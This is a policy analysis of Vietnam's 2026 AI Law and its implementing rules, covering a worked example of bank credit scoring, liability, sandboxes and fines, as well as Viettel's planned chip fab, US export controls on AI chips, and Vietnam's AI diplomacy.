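### Example: a foreign credit system in a Vietnamese bank

The government wants banks to use more AI in lending. According to the State Bank of Vietnam, the government's August 2026 strategy promotes automated credit scoring based on customer records, open data and third-party data. For example, a Singaporean company could sell a Vietnamese bank a system that approves or rejects loans by itself.

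The company is the provider because the system carries its name, and the bank is the deployer. If the bank put its own brand on the system, it would also become a provider. Automatic credit decisions are on the list, so the system is high-risk. If loan officers used it only for advice and really made each decision themselves, it would probably not be high-risk.

The company prepares the dossier, notifies the ministry and arranges the conformity assessment. Decision 33 specifies the type of assessment for each listed system. The company must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam if credit systems need outside certification, but only a legal contact point there if it may assess itself. Once the system is running, the bank must use it only for its declared purpose, monitor its performance, make sure staff can intervene, and explain to applicants in general terms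 how it works.

Now suppose the system wrongly rejects a small manufacturer, which loses an order and suffers VND 500 million (about $19,000) in damage. Under Article 29 the bank has to pay, even if everyone followed the rules. It can then ask the Singaporean company to repay it, but their contract may limit the amount. If the contract caps repayment at VND 200 million, the bank bears the other VND 300 million. The manufacturer does not have to sue a foreign company or work out which of the two was responsible, though it would presumably still have to prove that the rejection caused its loss.

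The bank would not have to pay if the manufacturer caused all the damage on purpose, or in most cases of force majeure or emergency. A hacker who altered the system would be liable, and the bank or the provider would share that liability if its own failings let the hacker in.

If the system was running before 15 August 2026, it must comply by 1 September 2027. The AI Law itself gave that deadline only to health, education and finance systems in operation before 1 March 2026, and Decision 33 extended it to systems launched between then and 15 August. The bank can keep using the system in the meantime unless regulators find a risk of serious harm and order it to stop. A credit system launched in the six months after 15 August has only until 1 March 2027 to comply.

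### The sandbox and the development fund

Companies can also test a system in a sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials relax some of the rules. Decree 142 sets three levels of trial. The Ministry of Public Security handles the highest, which covers systems that process sensitive personal data or state secrets, or that connect directly to infrastructure important for national security. Provincial governments and other ministries handle the other two.

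A sandbox certificate sets the place, length and scale of the trial, and which rules officials will relax. Domestic generative models such as VNG's GreenMind could apply. Trần Anh Tú, a science ministry official, explained in Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) that the certificate gives no right to launch the product afterwards. Participants can receive some protection from civil, criminal and administrative liability only if they keep to the approved conditions. A successful trial can also count towards the conformity assessment, which may be its most useful benefit for a small company.

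Article 22 sets up a National AI Development Fund, which can take money from the state budget and from donors. It may finance research that fails, and its spending does not have to fit the fiscal year. This should make it easier to fund the risky research that Resolution 57 called for. The fund needs its own decree, which the science ministry was due to draft in 2026, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*. Start-ups and smaller firms can also get vouchers for computing time and help with the cost of conformity assessments.

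### What the AI Law leaves out

The AI Law does not apply to systems used solely for defence, security or cryptography. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for military and national security uses, but it covers ordinary police work. Vietnam's law does not define "security", and the Ministry of Public Security runs both the police and domestic intelligence, so it is unclear how much police surveillance is exempt. Policing is also not a category on the Vietnamese law's high-risk list.

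Vietnam's law sets no duties specific to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. In the EU, providers of these models must document how they work, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks. An October 2025 draft of the Vietnamese law, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), mentioned general-purpose models in its definitions. The final law mentions them only as something for the state to fund and develop.

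Decree 142 confirms this approach. Providers classify systems, and a model counts only as a component of a system, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on a downloaded model has to classify the chatbot, but the company that released the model has nothing to classify. This suits Vietnam, where developers mostly adapt foreign models, but a small firm may be responsible for the behaviour of a model it did not train and cannot fully inspect.

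The AI Law doesn't set fines itself but leaves them to the Government. Vietnam's Decree 401 caps fines at VND 200 million (about $7,700) for organisations and half that for individuals, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The decree takes effect on 22 December 2026. By comparison, the EU's highest fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

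Even these fines may not apply to breaches of the AI Law. The Government described Decree 401 as covering the digital technology industry, and an earlier draft dealt partly with companies that lie to obtain investment incentives, fining them VND 30 million to 60 million in standard cases, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Digital technology violators might face fines of up to VND 200 million*. This suggests the decree is mainly meant to enforce the Digital Technology Industry Law. Suspension is probably the strongest tool under the AI Law for now, since a bank that had to switch off its lending system for a month could lose far more than VND 200 million.

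### Data, cybersecurity and content rules

Other laws restrict what developers can train AI on and what people can publish. Article 7 of the AI Law bans using data to build or run AI in ways that violate their rules on personal data, intellectual property or cybersecurity.

The Law on Personal Data Protection took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Lao Động's *Processing personal data with AI must be classified by risk level*, it gives people the right to know about and consent to the use of their data and to request its deletion, and it requires companies to classify AI processing of personal data by risk. Developers will find deletion difficult because they cannot easily remove what a model has learned from a customer's record, even after erasing the record from a database. Collecting Vietnamese web pages in bulk is also risky, since many contain names, photographs and contact details.

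The data law's penalties are heavier than those in Decree 401. Anyone who illegally trades personal data can be fined ten times the proceeds, and a company that unlawfully transfers data abroad can be fined up to 5 per cent of its previous year's revenue. The detailed penalties came into force on 19 August, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* (2026), and they also apply to firms outside Vietnam. A foreign AI company with Vietnamese customers could therefore face heavier penalties under the data law than under the AI Law.

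The National Assembly has since passed a Law on Data Security, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026) reports that the law sorts data into five levels by the damage a security failure could do. Developers who use data from the upper three levels must obtain it lawfully and guard against poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data to change how a model behaves. AI systems that plan and act on their own must stay within set limits, keep logs and let people stop them. Data at the highest level cannot leave the country without the Prime Minister's permission or another legal basis.

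The rules on AI output mostly apply to the people who publish it. The 2025 Cybersecurity Law prohibits online material that opposes the state, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Under Decree 174, in force since 1 July 2026, people who share false, distorted or defamatory information on social media can be fined VND 20 million to 30 million, according to SGGP's *Vietnam to hike fines for social media violations under new decree* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Vietnam sets fines up to 50 million VND for fake news* gives a maximum of VND 50 million. Someone who posts a chatbot's invented story about a company or an official could therefore be liable for it.

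### Criticism and the government's reply

Some of the AI Law's terms are vague enough to allow censorship. Article 7 bans false content "capable of causing serious harm" to national security, public order or social safety. Officials do not have to show that any harm occurred or that the author intended it. The same article bans deceptive imitations of real people only when the deception is intentional, systematic and seriously harmful. AI must also respect the "cultural values of Viet Nam", which the law does not define. Vietnamese courts have imprisoned people for criticising the government online, so a cautious company will probably make its chatbot avoid political questions even where no rule clearly forbids an answer.

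Oversight is also weak. Vietnam has no independent AI regulator, and the science ministry both enforces the AI Law and promotes the industry, including in talks with NVIDIA. The Ministry of Public Security decides who may run the most sensitive trials, and its own security systems are exempt from the law. State agencies that use high-risk AI must publish an impact assessment, but they write it themselves and can withhold anything they classify as a state secret.

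The government replies that it regulates according to risk. The science ministry presented this approach in August 2026 while encouraging foreign companies to invest more in research, training and infrastructure, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam strengthens legal framework to promote AI cooperation and investment* (2026). The law gives businesses some protection, since low-risk systems need no filing and officials may ask only for information that is necessary and proportionate. The ministries also consulted industry on the implementing rules, and the software trade group BSA (2026) commented on the draft decree and draft list in February.

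This addresses companies' concerns about costs better than it addresses people's concerns about censorship. Article 28 may be the most useful safeguard for the public, as it requires officials to publish inspection results and any penalties. Outsiders could then see how regulators interpret the vague terms, at least in cases that do not involve state secrets.

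## Chip-making, US export controls and AI diplomacy in 2026

The AI Law governs software that mostly runs on foreign chips. Vietnam wants to make some of its own at Hoa Lac, near Hanoi, where Viettel broke ground on the country's first fab in January 2026, but the site still had no buildings by October. Vietnamese companies need American permission to import AI processors, and the US tightened its export rules in November.

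### Viettel's fab at Hoa Lac

The Ministry of Defence owns Viettel and assigned it the fab under a government resolution on technological self-reliance and national security, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam’s Semiconductor Industry Enters a New Strategic Phase* (2026). At the groundbreaking on 16 January, Viettel said it would finish construction on the 27-hectare site, bring in the technology and begin trial production by the end of 2027. Hai Yen (2026), in *Viettel commences work on Vietnam's first chip fab*, reported that the line would start at the 32-nanometre node and that Viettel would spend 2028 to 2030 improving the process. A small error in any of several hundred steps can ruin a chip, so engineers at a new fab have to keep adjusting the machines until most of the chips on each wafer work.

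The timetable has probably slipped. Reuters reporters who visited in October found the site overgrown, and satellite images showed no buildings, according to AsiaOne's *Vietnam's first chip plant unlikely to meet 2027 target* (2026). A person with direct knowledge of the project expected it to miss the 2027 target, and blamed Viettel's inexperience with chip factories and the difficulty of getting state money quickly. Viettel told Reuters that the work was on schedule. On 4 December the government's online newspaper reported that Viettel was carrying out the project but gave no new date (Báo Chính phủ's *Từ thiết kế đến chế tạo, Viettel đầu tư dài hạn* (2026)). Even experienced companies usually take about two years to build and equip a chip factory, so the source's account is more convincing than Viettel's.

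In January, Viettel did not disclose how much it was investing, according to Nguyen in *Viettel begins construction of Vietnam's first chip plant*. Authorities have estimated the cost at about $1.3 billion. Viettel has not named an established chipmaker that would supply the manufacturing process and train its engineers, and the lack of such a partner may be a bigger problem than the money. A process is a long recipe of temperatures, chemicals and timings that chipmakers develop over years and guard closely. Few 32-nanometre processes are available to license, since TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, skipped 32 nanometres and went to 28.

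The fab also needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers with light. Viettel has spent months in talks with the Dutch company ASML about a deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine, but three people familiar with the talks told Reuters there was no deal. Reuters could not learn which type of DUV machine they were discussing. For the most detailed layers at 32 nanometres, chipmakers normally use immersion DUV machines, which shine the light through a layer of water to print finer patterns. ASML needs a Dutch export licence to sell its current immersion models outside the EU. Simpler DUV machines are easier to buy but suit older processes. Viettel has since removed the reference to 32 nanometres from its website, which may mean it is considering an older process.

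### What a 32-nanometre line can make

Intel sold its first 32-nanometre processors in 2010. Chips of that generation are still good enough for telecoms equipment, car electronics, medical devices, industrial controllers and bank cards. Viettel named similar markets for the fab, as well as aerospace.

Viettel already designs some products of this kind. In December it exhibited a pair of chips for 5G base stations, a radio module for the X band (frequencies many radars use) and a security chip called VGC v1.0. VGC v1.0 encrypts and decrypts data in hardware, according to The Business Times' *Vietnam’s domestic chip push gains ground as Viettel, FPT unveil new capabilities* (2026). For now, Viettel must have them all made abroad. The Hoa Lac line might not suit all of them, because manufacturers often make radar components from gallium compounds instead of silicon.

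NVIDIA's AI processors are far beyond what such a line could make. The H100, the GPU in FPT's Hanoi data centre, has 80 billion transistors on a chip of 814 square millimetres, and TSMC makes it with a process from its 5-nanometre generation. NVIDIA's largest GPU in 2015 had 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres and used a 28-nanometre process, slightly more advanced than the one Viettel plans. At that density, an H100's circuits would fill seven chips of the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres.

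Viettel could in theory link seven large chips together, but the result would be a poor AI processor. Older transistors use more electricity for each calculation, and moving data between chips takes more time and energy than moving it within one. An H100 also needs stacks of very fast memory mounted beside the processor, which requires advanced packaging. Viettel cannot catch up just by improving its line, because TSMC's 5-nanometre generation uses extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes. The fab will not reduce Vietnam's need for imported GPUs, even if it opens on time.

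### Who would buy the chips

The government plans to create some of the demand for chips itself. In September 2026 officials were preparing a list of around 20 groups of specialised chips to prioritise in state purchasing, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam turns to specialised chips for its semiconductor industry* (2026). This follows the 2024 semiconductor strategy's advice to start with specialised chips. The list could help designers well before the fab opens, because they can sell chips that foreign factories make for them. But state agencies may end up paying more for worse chips, and companies with a guaranteed buyer may have little reason to improve.

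State orders are unlikely to make the fab profitable. Viettel has not published its planned output, but a rough estimate can assume 1,000 wafers a month, which is tiny by industry standards. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 2,700 chips of 25 square millimetres each, so the fab could make at most 32 million a year. If Viettel spreads $1.3 billion over ten years, construction and equipment alone add $4 to the cost of each chip, which is more than many simple controllers sell for. With ten times the output, the added cost falls to 40 cents, assuming the same budget would pay for such a line, but Viettel would then have to sell more than 300 million chips a year, or three for every person in Vietnam.

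India's Tata Electronics is spending $11 billion on a fab in Gujarat with an experienced Taiwanese partner, PSMC, and will begin at 55 and 90 nanometres before moving to 28. Viettel has about an eighth of that budget, no known partner and a harder starting point. Industry sources told Reuters that Vietnam had tried and failed to persuade foreign investors to build a fab. The investors may have concluded that a fab there would lose money, particularly as Chinese fabs are adding capacity at mature nodes and pushing down prices.

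Packaging and testing looks like a better business for Vietnam. The country had 1 per cent of world capacity in 2022 and could have 8 or 9 per cent by 2032, according to an American industry forecast that Nguyen cited. FPT had begun trial operations at its own testing plant by November 2026.

The argument for the fab rests mainly on security and training. Vietnam's armed forces need chips for radars and encrypted communications, and a domestic fab could protect them against a foreign embargo or a supplier that hides a flaw in its products. This argument is reasonable, but a fab still depends on imported machines, spare parts, chemicals and software updates for as long as it runs, and the Dutch or American government could block some of them.

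Training is a stronger argument for a domestic fab. Universities can teach circuit design with software, but people learn to run a fab mostly by working in one. The US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in the region, argues that domestic plants would also persuade engineers to stay in Vietnam. A small research line of the kind the 2024 strategy envisaged could provide this training even if it made no profit. But the cost is high, as $1.3 billion could pay for the state's proposed AI computing centre four times over.

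### What the US lists mean for a Vietnamese buyer

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. Its rules also cover many products made outside the US with American technology, including NVIDIA's Taiwanese-made GPUs. BIS puts countries of concern in Country Group D, which has several lists. Vietnam is on D:1, for national security, and D:3, for chemical and biological weapons. It is not on D:5, which lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

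If FPT orders a server with eight of NVIDIA's newest GPUs, the seller first checks how powerful the chips are and finds that they fall into a controlled category. It then looks up the destination and, because Vietnam is on D:1, must apply to BIS for a licence and explain who will use the server and for what. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on certain customers. D:3 matters much less for GPUs and mainly affects laboratory and chemical equipment. D:1 status can also make it harder to import some American tools for the Hoa Lac fab.

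The listing imposes a licence requirement, not a ban, and FPT and Viettel have each still acquired around 1,000 advanced GPUs for use in Vietnam. The requirement adds delay and uncertainty, which is expensive because the hardware loses value quickly. It also gives Washington leverage over Hanoi.

On 20 February 2026 President Trump promised to take Vietnam off the lists, according to the Vietnamese government. Removal requires BIS to amend its regulations. In late August Deputy Prime Minister Nguyễn Văn Thắng was still asking the US to remove Vietnam from D:1 and D:3, according to VietNamNet's *Đề nghị Mỹ xem xét công nhận Việt Nam* (2026). He also asked for recognition as a market economy and fairer treatment in trade disputes, so the lists are now part of a wider negotiation. The US had not announced a removal by early December.

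### The US rule of 19 November 2026

Vietnam's D:1 listing became more important in November, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued new controls on AI chips. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences, because BIS considers them likely places for chips to be diverted. Vietnam is not one of the five but still needs licences because it is in D:1. BIS added the five on top of "the current license requirements", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains cover all countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5.

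The law firm describes this as restoring an older requirement. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had replaced the country lists with a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. The new rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

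| Buyer of advanced AI chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Vietnamese company, with Vietnam on D:1 | Yes |
| Vietnamese company, if Vietnam leaves D:1 | Generally no, unless its data centre does large-scale work for Chinese companies |
| Malaysian company | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| American company's data centre in Malaysia | Generally no, but the seller must report the sale |
| Chinese company | Yes, wherever it is |

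The exemption for American companies applies to the five newly added countries but does not appear to cover D:1 countries, so an American cloud company might now find it easier to build an AI data centre in Malaysia than in Vietnam. Leaving D:1 would remove that disadvantage, but Vietnam could still face new restrictions because the Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the five, and BIS has threatened further restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

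NVIDIA has also reportedly halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, but not to Vietnam. This spares FPT and Viettel for now, though they could suffer if buyers in those four countries try to route orders through Vietnam and draw American attention to it.

The rule also requires data centre operators anywhere to have a licence if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in a D:5 country or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. To reach it, FPT would have to rent three-quarters of its Hanoi cluster to Chinese companies, and Viettel almost nine-tenths of its H200s. About 200 of the B300s that FPT has been adding would also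 be enough.

Linked data centres count together, so FPT may have to add up Chinese use of its Vietnamese and Japanese sites if it runs them as a single system. The rule exempts systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts. An operator already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. FPT's known partners from Taiwan and South Korea do not count towards the threshold, but FPT will have to check who owns its other customers.

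US export controls could also slow Vietnamese companies that want to design advanced chips. When a company orders a chip at about 16 nanometres or below from a foreign factory, the factory must presume that it is a restricted AI processor unless there is evidence to the contrary. BIS has reduced the ways to provide that evidence for designers in countries that need licences for AI chips. This should not affect 32-nanometre products, which are above the threshold.

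### Balancing the US and China

Vietnam buys American AI hardware while welcoming Chinese manufacturing. On 29 November 2026, ten days after the US rule took effect, the Vietnamese conglomerate Geleximco and the Chinese carmaker Chery began building a chip plant in Hung Yen, a province next to Hanoi. The first phase will cost about $70 million and have a capacity of 47 million chips a year, according to VnExpress' *Khởi công nhà máy chip bán dẫn và robot tại Hưng Yên* (2026). Assembly, packaging and testing should start in February 2028. The companies have announced no plans to make wafers there, so Viettel's plant would still be Vietnam's first fab.

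The two companies are also building a $30 million robot factory on the same industrial estate and opened a car factory there that day. Deputy Prime Minister Phạm Gia Túc said the chip plant would supply components, the robots would make production more efficient, and the car industry would buy the output. He linked the projects to an understanding between Vietnamese and Chinese leaders. He also warned the investors against doing only simple, low-value work that would leave Vietnam with a long-term dependence on imported technology. Báo Đầu tư's *Việt Nam bắt đầu bước vào “công xưởng chip”* (2026) presented the Hung Yen and Hoa Lac plants as part of the same approach, in which Vietnam starts with specialised chips and leaves the most advanced ones to others.

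Software follows a similar pattern, since VNG built its GreenMind model on an Alibaba model. Vietnam gains from having both suppliers. It can turn to Chinese firms for investment and free models when the US is slow to grant permission, and use American interest to bargain for better terms from China.

This balance works well as long as the two sides stay in different parts of the industry. A packaging plant for car chips should not worry Washington much, but a Chinese stake in a Vietnamese data centre would, because BIS now requires data centres and chip exporters to check their customers for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. Vietnamese companies may increasingly have to keep their Chinese business separate from their NVIDIA hardware.

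### ASEAN and the United Nations

Vietnam has supported international cooperation on AI while avoiding commitments that would limit its own choices. ASEAN's main text on AI is a voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the bloc's digital ministers endorsed in February 2024. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, security and accountability, and advises companies on how to apply them. In August 2026 Vietnam called for common principles on AI in the region. Similar rules would make it easier for firms such as FPT to sell AI services in neighbouring countries, and Vietnam could offer its AI Law as a model. But ASEAN decides by consensus and its members regulate AI very differently, so a binding agreement seems unlikely soon.

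The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024 without a vote. The US proposed one, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China the other, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue, again without a vote. Vietnam accepted these decisions, but so did every other member, so they are weak evidence of its views.

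Vietnam's record on weapons is slightly more informative. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for more talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained, but Vietnam did neither. Vietnam also belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that has called for a binding treaty on such weapons. Vietnam's AI Law, however, exempts military systems.

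Vietnam has been more active on cybercrime, and in October 2025 it hosted the signing of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, widely known as the Hanoi Convention. Countries that join must outlaw offences such as hacking and online fraud, and help each other collect electronic evidence. The convention would apply to criminals who use AI to write malicious software or deceive their victims, though it does not regulate AI itself. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

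Human rights groups fear that governments will use the convention against critics. Its rules on sharing evidence extend to any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In Vietnam, spreading propaganda against the state carries five to twelve years in prison, so the authorities could ask another country for a dissident's messages. The convention contains human rights safeguards and lets countries refuse some requests, but these protections depend largely on whether countries are willing to use them.

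### Risks from the most advanced AI

Vietnam does not appear to have taken a distinct position on the risks of the most powerful AI models, such as their use to develop biological weapons or people losing control of them. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm from such models. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore signed it, but Vietnam did not. Vietnam was probably not invited, so its absence does not show disagreement.

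Vietnamese law barely covers the subject either, beyond the limits that the Law on Data Security will place on AI systems that act on their own. No Vietnamese company trains frontier models, which may explain why the government has focused on access to AI. But Vietnamese banks, hospitals and ministries will use models that foreign companies train, and Vietnam currently has little influence over how those companies test them.
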